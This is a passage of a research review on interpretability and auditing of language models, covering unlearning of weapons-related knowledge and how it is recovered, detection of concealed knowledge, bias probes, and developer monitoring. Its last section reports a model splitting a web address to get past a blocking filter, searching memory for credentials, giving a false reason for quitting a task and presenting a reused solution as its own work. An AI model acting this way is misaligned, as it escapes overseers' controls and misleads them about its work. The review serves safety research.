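Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 percentage points and false if it was at most 15, and left out anything in between. They also removed claims that had a vague mechanism, did not hold up when they repeated the experiment, or involved an edit that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma.

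Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It scored 0.814 from the transcript alone, where guessing would score 0.5. When it could use a tool up to five times, it scored 0.810 with an activation oracle, 0.808 with an NLA and 0.812 with an SAE, so none of the tools improved its score.

The researchers tried hard to find a benefit. They repeated the test with Qwen3-8B as the target, with a reasoning model, and without the filters. They also varied how often Opus could use a tool and how many tokens it could examine, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. None of this helped. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the NLA: its score fell from 0.793 to 0.654.

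The tools did influence Opus's answers. With the NLA, Opus changed its yes/no answer for 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to predict that the edit would have no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The NLA explicitly stated the cause for three of the 479 true claims examined. Less direct clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but Opus could get most of the same information from the transcript. Adding the clues to its prediction improved the score by only 0.001.

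Karvonen and colleagues think an important difference between planted and natural behaviour is how conspicuous the evidence is. If "gold" is active in a conversation that never mentions gold, an investigator can reasonably suspect that it is the secret word. A natural behaviour is often caused by an ordinary part of the prompt that does not stand out, such as a parameter name. This explanation is plausible, but their statement that the same kinds of tools gave "clear uplift" in earlier games overstates how useful SAEs were. SAEs helped little in AuditBench and did not reliably help in the NLA game.

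The lack of a gain also doesn't show that the tools are useless. The researchers point out that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions, because anyone with access to the model can edit the prompt and see what happens. Interpretability tools are most useful for questions that such an experiment can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. Those cases could be easier or harder for the tools. The evaluation also excluded steering and other interventions, because these come close to running the experiment. All three tools read activations, so a method that traces the model's calculations or examines its weights might do better. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

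Defenders of these tools often recommend them for suggesting explanations to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this use with four cases from the NLA study, including the replies in Russian. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which predate the study, and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions and could have hinted at them by accident, but the result suggests that an inspector should ask a language model for hypotheses before using an expensive tool.

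CHIVE examines which part of a prompt caused an answer, whereas inspecting stored knowledge means finding what the model had stored before it read the prompt. These questions overlap when a model answers from memory. In one example from an earlier run, Gemma misread a piece of code, \*&a5, as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. Opus had to predict whether Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding program, and from the transcript alone it estimated a probability of 0.25. The NLA's explanations repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation and nothing specific to the program, which suggested that Gemma had memorised the association. Opus raised its estimate to 0.72, and Gemma made the same mistake when the researchers showed it the code by itself.

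## Studies of dangerous knowledge inside models

Karvonen and colleagues could show Gemma the code alone and read its answer to confirm that the model had memorised a wrong association. A direct question is a less reliable test of knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, because developers train models to refuse such questions and sometimes try to delete the answers.

### The WMDP questions

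The most common outside test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Subject experts wrote the biology questions about material that is close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself, such as general facts about virology. A high score is therefore indirect evidence of dangerous knowledge. It suggests that a model has learned a good deal about the surrounding field, but the model could still be unable to write a working protocol.

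Guessing gives a score of about 25%. With n questions, a guesser's score typically differs from that by √(0.25 × 0.75/n). This is about 1 percentage point for cybersecurity and 2 for chemistry, so a chemistry score of 28% could easily be luck. Scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to knowledge, for example if the right option tends to be the longest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a subset of the biology questions that is harder to solve by such shortcuts.

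A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may be refusing to answer, or may have the answer but fail to match it to the right letter. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model, can lower scores in several ways, only some of which remove the knowledge.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Researchers usually judge an unlearning method by two scores, as *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes. Accuracy on WMDP should fall, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, should stay where it was. Li and colleagues published a method of their own, RMU, along with their questions. If h is the model's activation at one middle layer before unlearning and h′ is the activation afterwards, RMU minimises

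average of |h′ − c·u|² on dangerous text + α × average of |h′ − h|² on ordinary text

Here u is a random direction, c sets its length, and α sets how heavily ordinary text counts. A model can satisfy the first term by detecting a dangerous subject and overwriting its activations with c·u, so the formula does not require removing any facts from the weights.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, based on a few days' work in 2024, found roughly that hazardous text filled the model's residual stream with meaningless content, which made the model incoherent. When the researchers counteracted this effect, a significant part of the hazardous knowledge came back, though not all of it.

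Tests from outside the model also suggest that much unlearned knowledge survives. In a Microsoft Research study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), models passed standard tests of forgetting but did worse when the researchers changed the questions. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives the highest recovery rate as 84.3% of tests. According to *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), even changes not meant as attacks, such as rounding the parameters to fewer digits, can reveal supposedly forgotten material.

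Some methods hold up better. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports a score of 27.23% on the cybersecurity questions after unlearning. Translating the questions did not raise the score, and disguising them as role-play or an audit raised it to at most 29.54%, a gain of about 46 questions out of 1,987. But all the scores came from multiple-choice answers, so a model that had kept the facts but could no longer choose between the options might produce the same result.

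Shone and Dunlap tested for this in public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material. These details come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. They asked each model to choose a letter, then removed the letters and compared the probabilities it gave to the text of each answer. Some models scored close to 25% on the first test. On the second, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

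Examining neurons helped show how the models lost their scores. With one group of methods, text about cybersecurity sets off a disturbance that disrupts the rest of the calculation, so the subject works like the trigger of a backdoor. This group includes the methods that look most successful on the ordinary test. With four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR), the right answer seems to form in earlier layers, but the last layers suppress it. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely. In these models, neurons that were already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, and sometimes hundreds of times as active with TAR.

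Reversing a very small part of these changes put some of the right answers back in first place. For two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, an intervention inside the model raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%. This would be hard to explain if the knowledge had gone. The model behaved differently when Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons that a fact depended on. Switching off between 44 and 273 neurons removed 15 of the 18 facts they tested, and a model that had lost the fact of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* named Borges instead of García Márquez.

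The count of 14 models comes from output probabilities, though, which a tester could obtain without looking inside the models if the developer made them available. The neuron analysis mainly helped explain the result. Ranking answers may also overstate what a model has kept, because the right answer is sometimes just the more natural sentence. Testing a model that had never seen the material would show how often that happens.

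Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. 凤凰网 describes a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who retrained models on some of the facts they had been made to unlearn, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining had not supplied the answers, most of them must still have been in the weights.

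Inspection can also guide the removal of dangerous knowledge. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) changes the strength of chosen sparse-autoencoder features while the model runs. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, object that most such methods leave the model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run it without the safeguard. CRISP instead uses the features to make a lasting change to the model. It can only target knowledge for which the autoencoder has a feature, and rare subjects often have none.

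### Measuring knowledge without an answer

An inspector would like to know whether a model holds something without relying on its answers at all. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure for this. They take a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and a version with the identifying details removed, and subtract the activations:

Δv = h(question) − h(anonymous version)

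The subtraction should cancel the grammar that both versions share and leave what the model associates with the subject. The researchers divide the questions into ten batches and average Δv within each batch, which gives ten directions. One of their measures of scatter is

1 − average of (cosine between two directions)², over all pairs

Scatter is 0 if all ten directions lie on the same line and close to 1 if they are unrelated. Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about authors invented for another test, using ten models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Scatter was higher for the invented authors in all ten models, by 0.69 on average.

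Familiarity may not be the only reason the Harry Potter questions produce a tight cluster. They all concern one fictional world, and if the 100 other questions concern several authors, the authors' names alone would push the activations in different directions. A comparison with a single invented world of the same size would be fairer. The measure also treats a subject as a whole, so a model trained only on newspaper reports about nerve agents might show the same tight cluster as one that had memorised a synthesis.

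The researchers also applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge with four kinds of attack. One kind recovered less from models with more scatter, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Scatter therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in rank, which is useful for a test that needs no attack but short of the "highly accurate" predictor described in the paper. Different measures worked better for other attacks, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. An inspector who doesn't know which attack to expect would have trouble using the scatter measurement.

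### Detecting concealment

A model might also claim not to know something because its instructions tell it to. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, asked whether an auditor could notice this without knowing the subject. They made models conceal what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy, and avoided weapons because safety training already affects how models respond to that subject. They trained some models further to answer questions on the concealed subject only if the question contained a password, and gave others only an instruction in the prompt.

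All the models then wrote short stories on unrelated themes. A small language model was trained to classify whether the model that wrote a story was concealing anything. This is a black-box test because the classifier had no access to activations. In the realistic version, the classifier's training included neither the model under audit nor the hidden subject.

For models of about 8 billion parameters, the classifier was right 98% of the time when concealment came from one common training method, but only 63% when it came from a prompt, where guessing would give 50%. Ten graduate students scored 70% and 64% respectively, though they often disagreed about individual stories. The training had damaged the models, whose stories were less fluent and contained about 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for the prompted models. The classifier may therefore have detected the damage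 more than the concealment, and concealment produced by gentler training could be harder to spot.

Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the classifier detected trained concealment at every size but did worse on prompted concealment as the models grew. It did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even when it was trained on stories from the same model. It gave every story the same label, and a larger classifier did not help. An older lie detector, which uses a fixed set of yes/no questions, wrongly flagged the honest version of Llama 3 70B.

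An inspector who has the weights can avoid prompted concealment by running the model without the prompt. The failure matters most for people who can reach a model only through a company's service, so Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights. Running the model without the prompt does not remove concealment trained into the weights, and it is unclear whether classifiers of this kind would catch it if the training did not visibly damage the model.

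Shone and Dunlap looked inside models for hidden behaviour. As 凤凰网 reports, they took 68 small add-ons that modify a model, 58 of which hid something, such as a false fact or a secret word. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. It correctly identified what was hidden 40% of the time from outputs alone, 61% when it could also push the model in the direction that the add-on had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well. One add-on made a model bring up Israeli food only from the year 2027 onwards. The behaviour never appeared during the audits because no prompt mentioned 2027, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

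This is a much larger benefit than white-box tools gave in AuditBench. However, the auditor could compare each modified model with the original, and narrow training tends to leave traces that make such comparisons easy.

### Which components produce harmful output

Even if a model holds dangerous knowledge, it has to comply with a request before the knowledge reaches a user. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, looked for the components responsible in six Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few keywords, one harmful and one harmless. They ran the harmful prompt, replaced the activations of one component with those from the harmless run, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards the harmless ones:

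indirect effect = |P(harmful) − P(harmless)| − |P(harmful, component replaced) − P(harmless)|

P is the list of next-token probabilities, and the vertical bars add up the absolute differences over the vocabulary, so a distance is at most 2. Late layers had the strongest positive effects, middle layers had almost none, and in the last layer the replacement moved the predictions further away. The effect came mainly from feed-forward blocks. In one Qwen model, late feed-forward blocks reached about 0.15, while most attention blocks stayed near zero.

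The paper describes the layer experiment as swapping all of a layer's hidden states, but it is not entirely clear what that included. If it meant the whole residual stream at every token, the rest of the network would run exactly as it does for the harmless prompt, and every layer would score the maximum. The near-zero results suggest that the swap covered something narrower, such as only what the layer adds to the stream.

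Late layers would probably matter in any comparison of this kind, because they largely determine the model's next word. A control with two harmless prompts that need different answers would show how much of the effect is related to harm. The paper also concludes that a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate, but no small block of neurons had a significant effect on its own. That result could equally mean that the effect is spread over many neurons.

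*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* seems to conflict with this finding, since it places the neurons that matter most for handling harmful requests mainly in attention layers. These neurons make up less than 1% of all parameters and differ between languages. The two studies may be measuring different things, as one examines what defends against a harmful request and the other examines what moves the output towards a harmful answer. Neither locates the knowledge that the answer would use. In Pythia, the sport came from the early layers, long before the model produced the word.

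### Keeping the knowledge out

A developer could avoid much of this trouble by removing dangerous material before training. Training data are text, which people and programs can search directly. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to the WMDP biology questions. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks.
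2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as much computing power as training the model, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which is 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The milder version uses the classifier in the final stage and removes 4.96% of the documents there.

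The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the biology questions. The filtered models did poorly on them, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models also resisted learning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so someone with more text and computing power might succeed.

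Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors might help such a filter with subjects that lack enough labelled text to train a classifier. But running them on hundreds of millions of documents would take far more computation than a keyword search.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, helps against this. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with information in the prompt. Anthropic adds that some abilities with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

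It is also hard to prove that filtering has removed a piece of knowledge from the training data. If 10,000 documents describe a procedure and the filter catches 99% of them, 100 remain, and small models can store a fair amount from 100 exposures. Even if no remaining document describes the whole procedure, its steps may still appear in ordinary textbooks.

Screening probably works less well against bad dispositions than against facts. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a result by Conmy in which a model that learned from another model's answers picked up political censorship and a tendency to blackmail, even after filtering had removed the documents that obviously showed the trait. A synthesis route has to appear in the data in some form before a model can memorise it, so a filter has something definite to look for. A disposition may be spread over thousands of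 documents that each look harmless.

Filtered models could also make inspection tools easier to evaluate. Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal test of their measure would be a model trained on data that provably exclude a subject, but that training one would cost too much. O'Brien and colleagues have published something close, a set of models with the same architecture, some trained with the biology material and some without it. An inspector could run a tool on both kinds without knowing which is which, and count how often it reports biology knowledge in the filtered models, which should have very little.

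## Studies of social bias inside models

O'Brien and colleagues could leave virology out of a model's training data, but nobody could leave out gender or race. A model must have stored the fact that Emily is usually a woman's name to choose the right pronoun, and it must have stored the stereotype that nurses are women to explain what is wrong with it. An inspector should therefore expect to find these concepts in every model, so the important question is how they influence its decisions.

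A bias is harder to inspect than a fact because it is a difference between answers. One correct answer is enough to show that a model has stored Michael Jordan's sport. But if a model rejects a job applicant called Lakisha, the inspector has to submit the same résumé under the name Emily to learn whether the name mattered. Even then, the résumé may have been a borderline case, so the usual measure is the interview rate for one group minus the rate for the other, over many pairs of résumés that differ only in the name. Asking the model directly about the groups is no substitute. In *GKnow* (2026), an Olmo model changed its answer about whether doctors are usually men or women when the researchers reversed the order of the two options.

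Economists tested human employers with paired résumés long before language models existed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a 2004 experiment in which White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. Gaps in language models are often much smaller, so audits need many pairs to detect them. If a model decides differently on the two résumés in 5% of pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.05/n) for n pairs, or 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 pairs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 Black–White pairs per model, which would reduce the standard error to 0.14 points at the same 5% rate.

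### A bias that came back

Earlier studies had found that a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to discriminate largely removed racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with simple prompts, then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instructions against bias. In Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. The gaps all favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's company description made little difference.

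The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and it never mentioned either as a reason.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. For race, they worked as follows in each layer:

1. They ran the model on artificial decision scenarios and averaged its activations separately for White and Black people, giving r₊ and r₋.
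2. They subtracted one average from the other, divided each number by its normal spread, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave the race direction u.
3. They calculated the midpoint between the two groups, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. While the model read a résumé, they replaced every activation v with v − (v·u − b)u.

If the averages along u are 3 for White people and 1 for Black people, b is 2, and every activation now has a value of 2 along u. The researchers did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates fell to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. The method also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group from a historically Black college, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. These results are good evidence that the models had been using these directions in their decisions.

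The damage to the models' other abilities varied. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma 3 12B. In settings where the models had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points. Setting the activations along u to zero instead of to the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The white-box method only removed the bias, which an ordinary black-box test had already found. The scenarios also lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps in real hiring could be different.

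### Steering as a test for bias

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use a model's internal state for the test itself. To audit a model for gender bias in lending, they first run it on sentences with gendered language and derive a gender direction v from its activations. Then they give it a loan application that lists the applicant's gender as unknown, and change the activation h in one layer to

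h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀)·v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and h₀ is the average activation for neutral texts. Subtracting ρv̂ removes any gender signal that the application already carries, and λv adds a chosen amount. The researchers scale v so that λ = −1 and λ = 1 roughly match the most masculine and most feminine signals the model normally produces. They try values of λ in steps of 0.2 and fit a straight line to the model's decisions. The slope is the sensitivity score, and a slope near zero means the gender signal hardly affects the decision.

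The four tasks were convicting or acquitting a defendant based on one sentence of speech, rating loan applicants, admitting students, and answering medical exam questions. Steering and black-box tests both found little bias in admissions and medicine. For loans, the scores below show how much more often, in percentage points, the models predicted bad credit for women than for men. A negative score means they predicted it more often for men.

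| Model | Black-box, gender stated | Black-box, strongly gendered names | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

An auditor who changed only the stated gender would have missed most of the bias in Llama and got its direction wrong in Fin-Llama3. The names column suggests that steering had found a real bias, but it also shows that a black-box test can find the same bias if the auditor chooses suitable names. The steering scores are not fully comparable with the other numbers because they measure the change per unit of λ. Moving from one extreme to the other covers two units, or about 10 points for Llama.

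The criminal cases are less encouraging. For Saul-7B, a model specialised in law, steering towards "Black" gave a conviction score of 19.66 with one direction but only 4.62 with another derived from different texts. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often than White ones, by 6 to 15 points, whereas steering towards "Black" made all four convict more often. Cyberey and colleagues argue that the black-box tests are unreliable because stating the defendant's race and implying it through dialect gave such different results. But models may respond differently to a label and a dialect, and the steering score would have wrongly predicted the effect of stating the defendant's race in a case file.

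Auditing 1,000 loan applications at 11 values of λ takes 11,000 runs for each concept, which requires little compute for models of this size but does require their weights. A black-box audit can use a company's ordinary service, where queries are the main cost. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries needed by training two small models to imitate the answers received so far. One makes the gap between groups as large as those answers allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The auditor then queries the texts on which their outputs differ most. For a hate-speech detector with a planted bias, this method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap in accuracy to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini identifying professions from biographies, it needed 340 instead of 1,748. However,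 the true gap there was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The auditor also needs texts with known correct answers and group labels.

### Representing race without using it

A probe that can read race or gender from a model's activations does not show that the model discriminates. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. But the length of the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from almost zero to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

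The difference seems to have grown mainly because all the activations grew. It was about 1% of their size both in the middle of the model and near the end.

Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of this signal to the activations to test whether it could affect decisions. Adding it at 40 times its natural size in certain middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for White-named applicants into denials. Pushing the activations for rejected Black-named applicants towards "White" produced few approvals. They conclude that testing outputs is not enough, but this experiment only weakly supports that. The signal is naturally 1% of the size of the activations, so the enlarged version was 40%, far more than any name would add. As a control, they used differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect, but those differences were also shorter, so the push was weaker. A push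 of equal length in a random direction would have been a better control.

The attempts to produce bias through prompts are more relevant to how people use models. Another model searched for prompts that would make Gemma discriminate without openly instructing it to. With the most effective prompt, Gemma approved 37.6% of White-named applicants and 10.0% of Black-named ones. That prompt and the second most effective one both included an instruction to consider the applicant's name. The two that did not mention names produced gaps of 7.8 and 1.8 points. Together with the hiring results, this suggests that a model that represents race could discriminate under other instructions, even if it does not in a given test. A tester can look for such instructions without access to the model's activations.

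Finding a representation of race in a model does not show which group the model would favour. Gemma 3 12B favoured Black candidates in realistic hiring tests, but it denied mortgages when researchers pushed its activations towards "Black".

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found a similar split between what a model represents and what affects its output. They rewrote requests for help with emails and job applications to add or remove features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "isn't it?". Requests with these features got plainer and less formal replies. Asking the model to sign off with a woman's or a man's name made no significant difference. Probes identified the writing style with 99% accuracy and the gender of the name with 72%, so the name was represented but apparently not used. The comparison is loose, because the probes read Llama 3.2 3B, while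 the test with names seems to have used GPT-4. Probes can also be expected to tell apart two sets of prompts that contain different words.

Even when a model uses an attribute, it may do so in layers other than the ones probed. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that probes can detect stereotypes from the middle layers, well before the layers that drive the output.

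A model can be biased even when a probe fails to detect it. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives an example in which one probe on one model scores 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on realistic text where 70% of sentences don't mention any group, and 0.55 on a small sample with even fewer clues. Most of the drop from 1.0 to 0.70 is unavoidable. If 70% of the sentences from each group contain no clue, 49% of comparisons are between two such sentences, and the probe can only guess. Even a perfect probe would then score about 0.76 (1 − 0.49/2).

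### How training changes the effect

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Across 177 occupations, the trained models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The training made the gender and race effects about five times as large. It also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235–352%. Before the training, they barely responded to qualifications, so part of the increase in bias probably comes from the models learning to do the task.

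The researchers also measured how this training changed each attribute's contribution to the decision inside Olmo 3 32B. Averaged over layers, the change was +0.184 for race, +0.094 for gender and +0.049 for disability. Disability ranked last, as it did in the models' behaviour, but someone who saw only these averages would have expected disabled candidates to gain slightly and Black candidates to gain more than women. The change for disability was negative only in the deeper layers.

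### Whether removing a bias moves it elsewhere

If the directions for race and religion overlap, changing an activation along one also changes it along the other. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used one of four methods to reduce bias about race, religion, gender or profession, then measured all four kinds of bias. Two methods removed a bias direction from the activations, one edited the weights and one used a prompt. The targeted score improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and scores for the other kinds of bias worsened significantly in 31.5%.

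A worse score does not always mean more bias, because it combines stereotypes with coherence:

score = coherence × min(s, 100 − s)/50

Here s is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, and 50 is ideal. If coherence falls from 90 to 80 while s stays at 60, the score falls from 72 to 64, even though the stereotyping has not changed. When bias was measured by s alone, removing a direction from one layer reduced the targeted bias in 35% of runs, and removing it from the last five layers did so in 42.5%. Editing the weights reduced the bias in 72.5% of runs, but its effects varied widely.

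Karvonen and Marks got much better results, perhaps because they used larger models, changed every layer and moved activations to a midpoint instead of removing the direction. They did not test whether bias over age, religion or disability got worse. Such side effects would not be surprising, since *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) cites a study of older kinds of machine learning in which making a system fairer for one attribute made it less fair for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average.

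Removing a stereotype at the level of neurons is also difficult. *GKnow* reports that switching off neurons that seemed to respond only to gender stereotypes, and not to factual gender, was not enough to change the model's final predictions.

### Biases nobody has named

Every method so far starts with a bias that the inspector has already named. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also automates the naming. A language model reads 30 applications for a job, a loan or a university place and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. The system then writes versions of each application with more or less of an attribute and counts how often the decision changes in each direction. It requires stronger evidence the more attributes it tests, and discards those that the tested model gives as reasons in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

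In seven models, the system found the familiar gender and race biases and some that earlier studies of these tasks had not covered. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who knew Spanish by 4 percentage points, although the job did not require it. Gemma 3 27B favoured loan applications that suggested good English by 4.8 points and those in a formal tone by 4.4. A preference for formal English could easily disadvantage immigrants, although none of these traits is a protected attribute in the way that race is. In a separate test, the system found 34 of 40 planted biases that the model had been told to hide.

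This black-box method can only test attributes that the language model generates. White-box tools could in principle reveal others, since Templeton and colleagues found features for gender bias without deriving them from labelled examples. But when Tripathy and Buckmann searched sparse autoencoders from four layers of Gemma for features that distinguished Black-named from White-named applicants, none of the features they found were related to race, even though race was what they had varied. Each autoencoder had only about 16,000 features, so a larger one might have done better.

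## Records of use by developers, and what it costs

Tripathy and Buckmann had to work with an open model and autoencoders that someone else had published for it. A developer can build tools for its own model, run them throughout training, and check the results against the training data. Anthropic seems to have published more about this than any other developer, mostly in its system cards, which are long reports on the testing of each new model.

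### What Anthropic found before release

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in staged situations where it could do something dangerous. A model that recognises that a situation is staged may behave better than it otherwise would, and it may not mention its suspicion. Anthropic looked for this unspoken suspicion with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate a model's activations into paragraphs of text. In a test of whether a model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the NLA text showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. It did so on 26% of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

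The low figure for real conversations suggests that the NLA doesn't describe every input as a test. But those conversations also cover different subjects, and the same gap would appear if the NLA simply associated tidy programming problems with benchmarks. Real coding sessions would make a fairer comparison.

A finding is much stronger when somebody can confirm it without the tool. Anthropic did this for the replies in Russian when it later found their cause in the training data. An inspector without access to that data would have had only a plausible guess.

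*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of findings about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model searching the memory of running programs for login credentials. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. The sparse autoencoder behind this finding covered a single layer, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a companion page. Anyone who read the model's commands could see what it was doing, so the features mainly provided evidence that the search was not an innocent mistake.

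Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a much larger operation:

1. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes covered a fixed list of concerns, including dishonesty, cheating on tasks and awareness of being tested.
2. A program based on Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.
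3. A Claude investigator applied an NLA to worrying transcripts and looked for places where the activations did not match the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that this turned up, but never used the probe scores directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to keep the bad behaviour and change only the activations that the probes measure.

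In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter had blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments to get past the filter. The NLA's explanation at those fragments was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, the model gave up an exhaustive search after one step. The explanations mentioned a token budget that was running out, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. A careful reader of the transcripts could have noticed the split address and the early stop without the NLA. The NLA added a possible reason for each, which was more useful in the second case because the transcript contained no hint of one.

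A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had used a finished solution from the project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. This was a lucky find, but it also means that a high score on the probe is weak evidence of boredom.

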